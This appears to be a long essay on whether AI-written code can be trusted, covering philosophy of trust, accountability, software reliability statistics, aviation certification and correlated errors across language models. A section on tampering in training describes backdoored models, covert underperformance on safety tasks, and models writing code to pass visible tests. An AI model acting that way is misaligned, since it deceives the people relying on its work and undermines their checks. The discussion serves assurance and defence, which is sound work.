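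If trust requires something like this, it's hard to see how a machine could deserve it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* describes a dilemma. If trusting a system just means having good grounds to expect it to perform well, "trustworthy" adds nothing to "reliable". Engineers already define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. But if trust also involves the other party's motives, calling a machine trustworthy looks like a category mistake. The paper still defends the phrase "trustworthy AI", arguing that the usual views overlook the ethical choices involved in designing and using AI.

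Few people would be tempted to talk about a compiler's motives. If users had found the secret password, they could have felt betrayed by Thompson, but hardly by the compiler. Language models are a harder case because they apologise, make promises and express concern. This is weak evidence of goodwill, since they learned from text in which people do these things. Durán and Pozzi list some philosophers who nevertheless attribute minimal agency to AI systems, enough for the systems to have commitments.

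### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen thinks that people can also trust objects, in a sense that doesn't involve motives. Experienced climbers trust their ropes in this sense. They have stopped wondering whether the rope will hold and can concentrate on the climb. Trusting something this way means being disposed to rely on it without questioning it and to resist reopening the question, though strong enough evidence can overcome that disposition. Someone crossing a muddy field full of holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, because they test every step.

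This kind of trust is an attitude, and having it doesn't make it justified. Nguyen describes being hit head-on by a driver who had lost control, and being unable to trust other drivers afterwards. Nguyen's estimate of how well the average driver behaves hadn't changed, and Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before, but no longer felt at ease doing so. So someone can lose the attitude while their reasons stay the same. People can also acquire it without any reasons, as toddlers do when they eat whatever a parent hands them.

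Nguyen gives two reasons why trusting a phone or a rope isn't just trusting whoever made it. First, the makers of some technologies, including machine-learning systems, don't understand how they work inside. Second, a climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know whether it will still hold after years of use, not what its manufacturer intended. Similarly, the skill of a program's original programmers is little evidence of its condition after AI agents have been changing it for a year.

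The attitude saves effort by removing checks, and Nguyen argues that this also makes people vulnerable. A programmer who no longer reads an agent's changes has adopted this attitude. Another programmer, like the walker in the muddy field, may use the same agent just as much but test every change and limit what the program can reach. Nguyen also points out that how a trusted technology works can change without its users knowing. The company behind a coding agent can replace the model inside it, and programmers who stopped checking because the old model was good may not check the new one.

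### Koskinen's missing person

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that science needs trust in Baier's stronger sense. Research teams divide their work, and members often lack the expertise to check each other's part, so they have to trust one another not to fake results or work carelessly. Training, peer review and record-keeping reduce the need for this trust, but reviewers have to be honest too. Koskinen calls the claim that science needs such trust the necessary trust view, and reports that it is widely accepted among philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together.

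On this view, a biologist may use a microscope without understanding it because the biologist trusts other people who do understand it and can take responsibility for how it works. Koskinen argues that many AI tools don't allow this kind of trust. They are *essentially* opaque in Humphreys's sense, meaning that human beings, including the developers, can't know all the relevant steps, given their limits. Somebody can still take the blame if the tool goes wrong, but nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, and the tool itself isn't the sort of thing that can be responsible, so scientists who use it are relying on it blindly.

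The argument applies less directly to software that a model has written. A scientist who classifies images with an AI system relies on an opaque process for every result, but when a model writes `split`, the opaque process runs once and produces three lines of code that anybody can learn to read. A programmer who works out why those lines are correct can take informed responsibility for them, whatever happened inside the model. The chain that Koskinen describes is then intact, with the programmer in place of the microscope's designer.

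But it's intact only if somebody does that work. If nobody reads a generated program, its users are as badly off as Koskinen's scientists, even though somebody could have read it. Large programs are somewhere in between. Each engineer on the Claude Code team can take informed responsibility for how they check changes and for the parts they know, but none can for the whole program.

### Whether reliability is enough

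Many philosophers think that Koskinen asks for too much. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists may rely on an opaque computer simulation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. They can show this by testing it, examining how similar methods have performed and drawing on expert knowledge, without seeing every step inside it. Koskinen accepts that this account describes scientific practice well, but objects that it doesn't distinguish trust from reliance or address responsibility.

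A defender of reliability could answer that this isn't a defect. According to the necessary trust view itself, scientists trust each other because they can't check everything, and they have designed many of their practices to limit the need for trust. That makes trust look like a substitute for evidence. If a laboratory has excellent evidence that a program gives correct results, it's unclear which beliefs about those results would be better justified if someone were also responsible for them.

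I find no easy way for Koskinen's side to answer this for a single, thoroughly checked program.

Relying on evidence still requires trust, however, because most people get the evidence from someone else. The program itself may only need to be reliable, but the people who report on it also need to be truthful. For example, anyone who relies on Claude Code because its team now has to undo fewer changes is trusting the team to have counted honestly.

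### Who answers for a model's code

Suppose the owner of the bill-splitting app had published the rounding version and left a few thousand households with accounts that don't add up. The model could apologise and would probably fix the function in seconds, but it couldn't repay anyone, and it has no reputation or livelihood to lose. Ori Freiman warns that talk of trustworthy AI could assign responsibility to things that nobody can hold responsible, and so weaken the social arrangements that depend on accountability.

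The company that trained the model can answer for the training and for what it told customers about the model's performance. But it never saw the bill-splitter and didn't know what the owner wanted it for. The owner did know, and decided to publish it. That makes the owner the most natural stand-in for an author, but only in part, because the owner can explain which tests they ran and why they thought these were enough, but not why the model wrote code that rounds.

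Engineers have long been answerable in roughly this way. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes them as people who "stand behind" the things that others use. Drivers who rely on a bridge are also indirectly trusting engineers they don't know. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers, much of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, who had extended a type of design beyond its earlier uses without sufficient testing. People could judge Cooper by whether he had done the checks the design needed, and they can judge someone who publishes generated code by the same standard.

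Nickel adds that responsibility has since spread, with people also blaming companies and government regulators for more recent failures such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal. AI-written code spreads it further, among the model's maker, the coding agent's maker, the programmer and the seller, and each can blame another. Someone who has a model write a program for their own use has no programmer to complain to. They can accept that risk for themselves, but not for other people the program affects, such as flatmates whose money it divides.

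Holding someone accountable for a program makes it more dependable only if it changes what that person does. A seller who must pay for mistakes has a reason to test more and can be expected to fix faults. A seller who signs off on code without looking at it gives customers someone to blame, but hardly any more reason to believe the code is correct.

### Malice and tampering in training

A person who plants a fault in code does so intentionally, but a fault in a model's code could reflect someone else's intention, such as that of an outsider who tampered with the training data or an employee who misused access to the training process. The model might then write sound code in general and faulty code in particular circumstances. It's also possible that nobody intended the fault, and training produced a disposition to do worse work in some situations. Thompson's story has no counterpart to this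 unintended case, since somebody had to write the altered compiler.

Inspecting the model is no more likely to reveal such a disposition than reading the source code was to reveal Thompson's change, because researchers can still only partly interpret models. Wheeler's test doesn't work for models either. A second build can expose a discrepancy in a compiler because the source code specifies how the compiler should behave, but no text specifies how a model should respond to every request. Training a second model on the same data could also reproduce any disposition the data caused. Models may also pass on faults as compilers do. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, presumably including some that the company uses to build later versions of Claude.

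People who use a model's source code are better off in one respect than the users of Thompson's compiler, because any fault the model introduces is where people can read it. Readers may miss the fault, but reading can work. In 2003, somebody tried to add a back door to Linux with two lines that looked legitimate. The project's tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers recognised the attack when they examined the change. A machine-checked proof would give stronger assurance, because it holds whatever the author's motives were, provided that its trusted base works and the specification rules out the harm.

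Someone who has only the model's record is in a weaker position. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is evidence that the quality of a model's work can depend on what the task is for. A low failure rate on accounting software may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same model writes a login program, even if the two tasks look equally difficult. The person would also have to count the model's failures on login programs, and even a careful count could miss a fault that appears only when one particular password is entered.

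## Flight-control software: how much failure-free testing can show

A planted fault can escape almost any number of tests, but most faults are accidental, and ordinary use would eventually expose them. Testers can estimate how often these accidental faults cause failures by running the program. The less often a program is allowed to fail, the longer this takes, and the software that moves an airliner's control surfaces must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) took the requirement to be a failure probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for a ten-hour flight and calculated how much testing it would take to show that a program meets it.

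### A million years of testing

It may seem odd to give a program a probability of failing. Programs don't wear out, and a simple one either handles a particular input correctly or doesn't. Chance comes in through the inputs. A flight-control program reads its sensors ten or more times a second, and nobody can predict when the readings will next form a combination that it handles wrongly. If the chance of this is the same for every input, failures arrive at random at some average rate of λ per hour. The probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is then

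1 − e^(−λ*t*),

which is almost exactly λ*t* when λ*t* is small. For ten hours and a probability of 10⁻⁹, λ has to be 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A program that only just meets the requirement will therefore run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it first fails.

Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and one failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of these systems would rarely allow more than ten copies, and with ten the average wait is over 100,000 years.

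The calculation is discouraging because flight-control programs handle so many inputs. At ten inputs a second, a program handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so the failure probability per input has to be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a program received only one input a month, and a tester could try ten a second, testing it to the same requirement would take about 16 days.

### Why repairs don't help enough

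Testers normally repair the faults they find, which improves the program. Reliability growth models extrapolate this improvement to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried the approach on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. In the trend they fitted, each repair cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value, so 23 repairs would be enough to meet the flight-control requirement.

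But testers can't repair a fault until it has caused a failure. Failures would eventually become so rare that finding the 23rd fault would take about 10¹⁴ tests, or 340,000 years at ten tests a second. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Data from other software show the same diminishing returns. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a command-and-control system whose estimated average time to next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and repair. After 74,364 seconds, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, so nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults can cause failures very rarely. In a study of large IBM systems,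 about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as new and counting only its failure-free operation since the last repair.

### The rule of three

A tester who runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is below 3/*n*. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. If *p* were 3/*n*, this chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%. For 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/*n*.

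Strictly, the 95% describes the method, in that a program with a failure rate above the bound would pass all the tests less than one time in twenty. But someone who starts out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and then sees no test fail, will also be about 95% sure that the rate is below 3/*n*.

If the owner of the bill-splitting app checks 3,000 bills picked at random from those that households actually enter, and finds no mistakes, the owner can be fairly confident that the app gets fewer than one bill in 1,000 wrong. For many programs, testers can show much lower failure rates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on a single processor core. At that speed, it would take about four hours to run the 4.6 million failure-free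 tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, that a program fails less than once in a million runs. Some programs have so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all, which makes statistics unnecessary.

For flight control, the rule requires 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, which passenger service wouldn't supply either. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same software and no failures, a year's flying would support a claim of one failure in ten million hours, a rate a thousand times higher than the requirement allows.

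### What the rule assumes

The rule applies only if testers draw their inputs from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the program receives in real use. The version of the bill-splitter that gives everyone the same rounded share will pass a million tests if every total divides evenly, but those tests provide no evidence about totals that don't.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist that the two distributions must be identical, because a small difference can matter a great deal. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If past users never entered that combination but a new user's equipment occasionally produces it, the program will fail despite its excellent record. The difference may also be in an input that nobody thought to record.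 In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

The tests must also be independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. A program that slowly fills its memory might pass a million one-minute tests, each with a fresh start, and crash on every ten-hour flight. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results showing that even slight correlation between failures can change the conclusions considerably.

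Finally, someone or something has to recognise wrong answers. A split bill can be checked by adding up the shares, but checking a flight-control program requires knowing how far each control surface should have moved. Ashmore's set-up got its answers by running an executable version of the specification, which took most of its time. The program under test could have run about a million cases a second alone. If a checker misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. But if the checker and the program are based on the same misunderstanding, the checker will miss every resulting failure, however many tests are run.

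Taken literally, these conditions disqualify most records of past use. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use that number in the formula. Each run from start-up to shut-down involves a long sequence of inputs that has almost certainly never occurred before, so they don't see how anyone could show that future runs will come from the same distribution. Ashmore argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is still good enough for many engineering decisions. That seems reasonable when the requirement is one failure in 1,000 uses and the program has passed a million realistic tests, but such an error matters much more when the evidence only just meets the requirement.

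### Starting from near ignorance

The rule of three bounds a program's failure rate, but people who rely on the program may care more about its chance of getting through some future period. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the person judging it started from near ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half.

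The calculation is short. Let near ignorance mean treating every failure rate λ as equally likely beforehand. A program with rate λ gets through *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*), so after *t* clean hours each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*). The chance of surviving another *s* hours is the average of e^(−λ*s*) under those weights:

∫ e^(−λ(*t* + *s*)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *t* / (*t* + *s*),

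where both integrals run from zero to infinity. This equals one half when *s* = *t*.

The chance of failing during a ten-hour flight is then 10/(*t* + 10), and reducing it to 10⁻⁹ again takes about 10¹⁰ hours without failure. These results don't depend much on how one represents ignorance. Another common choice, which gives more weight to low failure rates, raises the chance of another *t* hours without failure to about 71%. It also roughly halves the testing needed for the flight-control requirement, to about 570,000 years.

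### How aviation fills the gap

Airliners fly with this kind of software, so the people who approve it must be relying on something besides tests. They rely heavily on evidence about how the developers worked. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft in Europe, recognises the standard in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

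According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers have to write down what the software must do, connect each of its functions to a requirement and test that it satisfies every requirement. They also have to examine how it behaves when equipment fails or sensors supply bad data. The standard requires more evidence when a failure would have more serious consequences.

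This evidence captures some of the understanding that Naur thought only programmers could hold. The file for a well-run project records what each part of the program is for, and people who didn't write the program can check it. But the file doesn't contain a measured failure rate. DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, set no numerical requirement, on the grounds that the methods available at the time for estimating the probability of remaining errors weren't trustworthy enough.

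Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but objects that nobody has shown it to be sufficient. Surprisingly few data existed on how often software from a given development process fails in use. Even good data would give only an average for the process, and a particular program could be much worse.

The safety record of modern airliners, which defenders of the standard can cite, is consistent with failure rates well above 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, because no fleet has flown long enough to rule them out. Littlewood accepts that the record has vindicated the engineers who judged the aircraft safe before they entered service. But equally competent engineers misjudged the Ariane 5 rocket, which a software fault destroyed on its first flight in 1996.

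Assuming that software is nearly perfect can also lead engineers to improve the wrong parts of a system. In an example adapted from Ashmore, a system fails if a certain component fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The component has a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Engineers who treat the program as nearly perfect will spend their money on the component. But if the evidence supports only a failure probability of 10⁻² for the program, the probability that it and the backup both fail is 10⁻⁴, assuming they fail independently. This is ten times the component's, so the money should go to the program or its backup.

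### Understanding as a prior probability

Experts usually rely on informal judgement to combine evidence from tests with evidence about how the software was developed. For the reactor protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, they considered the development process, extensive tests and an automated analysis of the code. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the consensus was that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, but engineers re-examined the plant's overall safety case and found that this was enough.

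Bayes' theorem offers a more explicit way to combine the two. The assessor starts with a prior probability, *q*, that the program has no faults at all. This number expresses how much confidence the design, the authors' understanding of it and any analysis of the code deserve before testing. If the program is faulty, suppose that it fails on a fraction *p* of inputs. After *n* clean tests, the probability that it is faultless is

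*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

For example, let *q* be 0.5 and *p* be one in 10,000. A faulty program has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests, so if the program passes them all, the probability that it is faultless rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or 0.73. A faulty program has less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000 tests. The table shows how the result depends on the prior.

| Probability of no faults before testing | After 10,000 clean tests | After 50,000 clean tests |
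| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

A faultless program will never fail, however long people use it. Someone who starts from near ignorance and sees 50,000 clean tests can give the program only about a 5% chance of completing the next million uses without failing. Someone who sees the same tests but starts with the example's prior probability of 0.5 that the program is faultless can give it about a 99% chance. The difference comes from what each assessor knew about the program before testing it.

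Littlewood describes another way to combine a failure rate with a probability of faultlessness. Sizewell B has a complex protection system, with about 100,000 lines of software, and a much simpler hard-wired backup. If the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and the backup is simple enough for assessors to put only a 1% probability on its having any design fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. This would be much harder to show by testing the two together. The calculation pessimistically assumes that a faulty backup would fail every time the complex system does. It also assumes that the complex system is no more likely to fail if the backup is faulty, which Littlewood finds more plausible than assuming that two faulty programs fail independently.

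### The cautious version

The example with the prior of 0.5 conveniently assumes that a faulty program would fail once in 10,000 inputs. If it would fail only once in 100 million, the probability that the program is faultless stays at almost exactly 0.5 even after 50,000 clean tests. Assessors rarely know which failure rate is closer to the truth.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors avoid guessing. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors state only the beliefs for which they have strong evidence, such as a 50% probability that the program has no faults. Many complete sets of prior probabilities fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst answer to the assessor's question.

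Suppose an assessor with this 50% belief has seen *n* clean tests and wants to know the chance of *n* more. Write *y* for the chance that the program, if faulty, passes *n* tests. It then passes 2*n* tests with probability *y*², so the answer is

(0.5 + 0.5*y*²) / (0.5 + 0.5*y*) = (1 + *y*²) / (1 + *y*).

The chance of passing *n* more tests is lowest when *y* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. It is then 83%, compared with about 50% under near ignorance. The chance is higher when *y* is close to zero, because the first *n* tests would have exposed a faulty program, and when *y* is close to one, because a faulty program will probably pass the next *n* as well.

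The cautious estimate falls over longer periods of use, but never below the prior probability that the software is faultless. After 50,000 tests without a failure, the assessor can claim at least a 56% chance that the next million uses will also pass without one. Starting from near ignorance gives 5%, and assuming a convenient failure rate gives 99%.

Salako and Muhammad stress that this kind of caution is relative. The worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another, and the method is no more cautious than the beliefs the assessor puts into it. The 56% is therefore justified only if the 50% is.

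### What could support a prior for a model's code

An assessor of code written by people can base the prior on the team's expertise, on analysis of the code and on how well parts of it have worked elsewhere. If a model wrote the code, the closest equivalent to the team's expertise is the model's record on similar tasks. That record could be better evidence than a team's expertise in one respect. Littlewood complained that few data connect development processes with failure rates, but researchers can easily collect such data for a model by having it carry out thousands of comparable tasks under the same conditions.

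However, a record shows only how many programs have had no known faults, and some of those programs may have faults that nobody has found. The IBM data suggest that many faults would stay hidden for centuries of ordinary use. The record may also be weak evidence about a new model, so an assessor who follows Littlewood's advice about repaired programs would restart the count when a developer replaces the model.

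Longer programs are also less likely to be faultless. Suppose a model writes functions that are faultless 99% of the time. If faults occur independently, a program of 100 such functions has a 37% chance of being faultless, and one of 1,000 functions has a chance of about one in 23,000. In practice faults probably cluster, which would raise these chances somewhat, and repairs would also help. But a good record on small tasks can't by itself justify a prior of 0.5 for a large program.

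Analysis of the code is more promising because it concerns the particular program rather than the average program from its source. If somebody can show why every part of a generated program is correct, as in the earlier argument for the parcel function `band`, the prior can be as high as the argument justifies, whoever or whatever wrote the code. A machine-checked proof could justify an even higher prior, though Littlewood points out that if the proof is wrong, the assessor has no idea of the failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference suits this situation because it assumes nothing about a faulty program's failure rate.

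The prior also has to allow for deliberate faults, such as a secret password. Running 50,000 tests without a failure would barely change the probability of such a fault. Tests that the model could see while writing the program are also weak evidence, because it may have written the program to pass them.

### How regulators treat AI-written code

Aviation already has rules for software tools that do part of a developer's work. Under DO-178C, an organisation that relies on a tool's output without checking all of it by hand must qualify the tool, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Qualifying it means showing, under the companion standard DO-330, that the tool works consistently and suits its purpose. *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, from the American aerospace industry's trade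 association, AIA, says the aim is assurance that the tool does the work as well as a person would.

EASA (2026) took a similar position on AI tools in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. An organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't single out code-writing models, but they seem to count as such tools. If so, a model's code could be used in flight if it passed the full verification.

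Qualifying the model itself would be much harder. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that uses formal methods to search programs for faults, lists some of what DO-330 requires. A tool's makers must document its intended behaviour and limits, plan how to verify it, report and resolve anomalies, and ensure that developers use only the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's abilities may have to be qualified again. This is already a strain for a conventional research tool under active development. The makers of a language model would have to state its intended behaviour for an enormous range of requests, and they release new versions every few months.

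Most of the new rule-making concerns AI used in aviation operations, such as systems that advise pilots, rather than conventional programs written by a model. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

Other industries are also still writing their standards. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO 22440, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also list ED-324, an aviation standard planned for publication at the end of 2026.

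An advantage of EASA's approach is that people judge the program by what they can find out about it, whatever its origin. But DO-178C's long safety record comes mostly from software that human teams wrote. Those teams had to think through the requirements and the design to produce the documents, so a complete file was some evidence that somebody understood the program. A model can generate the requirements, the test plans and the links between them as easily as the code, so the file is weaker evidence of understanding, and more depends on the people who verify the program. If they hand that work to a second model, it may make the same mistakes as the first, and the verification will be less independent than it looks.

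## Twenty-seven versions of one program: whether agreement is evidence

Having a second model verify a first model's program is a new form of an old idea. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Engineers could then build extremely reliable systems from ordinary programs, without the impossibly long tests that flight-control software would otherwise need.

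Some engineers also hoped to make testing less laborious. Finding the right answer to each of a million test cases takes a lot of work, but a computer can easily compare two programs' answers, so the engineers proposed to accept any answer on which both agreed. This too is safe only if separately written programs rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

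### The experiment

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It took up to 100 points from a simulated radar, checked 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other but could consult any books they liked.

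Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure.

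| Where the authors studied | Failures of each version on a million inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Virginia (versions 1 to 9) | 2; 0; 2,297; 0; 0; 1,149; 71; 323; 53 |
| Irvine (versions 10 to 27) | 0; 554; 427; 4; 1,368; 0; 62; 269; 115; 264; 936; 92; 9,656; 80; 260; 97; 883; 0 |

Individually, these were good programs. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together:

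| Versions that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some joint failures would happen by chance. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs and version 20 on 936. If their failures were independent, version 20 would fail on version 8's problem inputs no more often than on any others, so the expected number of joint failures would be

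323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3.

The actual number was 323. Version 20 failed every time version 8 did, although their authors studied on opposite sides of the United States.

The test that Knight and Leveson used covers all 27 versions at once. If version *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, and failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

*P₀* = (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *p₂₇*).

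The probability that exactly one version fails, *P₁*, is the sum of *P₀* × *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*) over all the versions, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. With the failure rates in the table, independence predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates the same number. The standard deviation is about 11, so the 1,255 joint failures were about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. An excess of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

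Voting still helped. On average, a majority of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one input in a million.

### Why people who never met made the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end, but at least two students handled only one of these cases. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

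Even different mistakes could make programs fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) attributed this to special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. They also thought minor changes in how people develop the software wouldn't do much to prevent such faults.

A model by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explains why separate work isn't enough. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion that would fail on input *x*. Two programs picked at random from this collection both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

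mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so programs will then fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never communicate and have different backgrounds.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that one program in ten gets any given hard input wrong, and that every program handles the rest correctly. A program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. Two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate we would expect if failures were independent. If programs that fail together give the same wrong answer, an answer that two programs agree on is wrong about one time in 10,000. Agreement therefore makes the answer ten times less likely to be wrong, rather than the thousand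 times we would expect if failures were independent.

An ambiguous specification can have the same effect. If nine programmers in ten misread a sentence in the same way, θ is 0.9 for every input that depends on that sentence, and agreement on those inputs is very weak evidence that the output is correct. Knight and Leveson didn't think this had happened in their experiment, because they had corrected the specification after an earlier study exposed ambiguities in it.

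Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the programs can fail together even less often than independence predicts. So varying the method can help, but only if it changes which inputs are hard.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment hadn't tested N-version programming properly. They called the experiment a small classroom exercise with inadequate testing and no proper development method, and said their own studies at UCLA had produced different results.

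In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA studies hadn't tested for independence. The most recent study had reported few identical faults among the versions, but different faults can still make versions fail together. That study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's programs had failed less often than those in any other study that reported failure rates. A similar NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, had also rejected independence.

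The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines aren't representative of industry. But professional experience didn't prevent shared faults in this experiment. The failures of a program by a participant with more than ten years of experience were correlated with those of a program by a student who had none. Knight and Leveson's conclusion was also narrower than their critics suggested. They concluded that these programs' failures weren't independent, so calculations that assume independence can be far too optimistic, but they didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless.

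### Joint failures too rare to see

Better programs might fail together so rarely that a test would never show it. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, a majority of three will fail about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose instead that two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Someone who tested the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failures and might conclude the versions were independent. The estimated failure rate would then be more than 300 times too low.

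The majority fails whenever any two of the three versions fail together, so the system fails at least as often as its worst pair. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show that every pair fails together less often than that, which takes as long as testing one program to the same standard. An experiment can therefore refute independence if joint failures are common enough to observe, but it can't establish independence for very reliable software. Extrapolating from less reliable programs doesn't solve this, because nobody can check the extrapolation.

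### Errors that language models share

Language models might share more errors than Knight and Leveson's students did, because the models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

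*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, though, and forecasting questions tend to produce shared errors anyway, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone has underestimated its probability.

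Some pairs of models share fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write from how much space a compression program could save by compressing their answers together. They also measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning, a more obvious method, made almost no difference to how often they shared errors.

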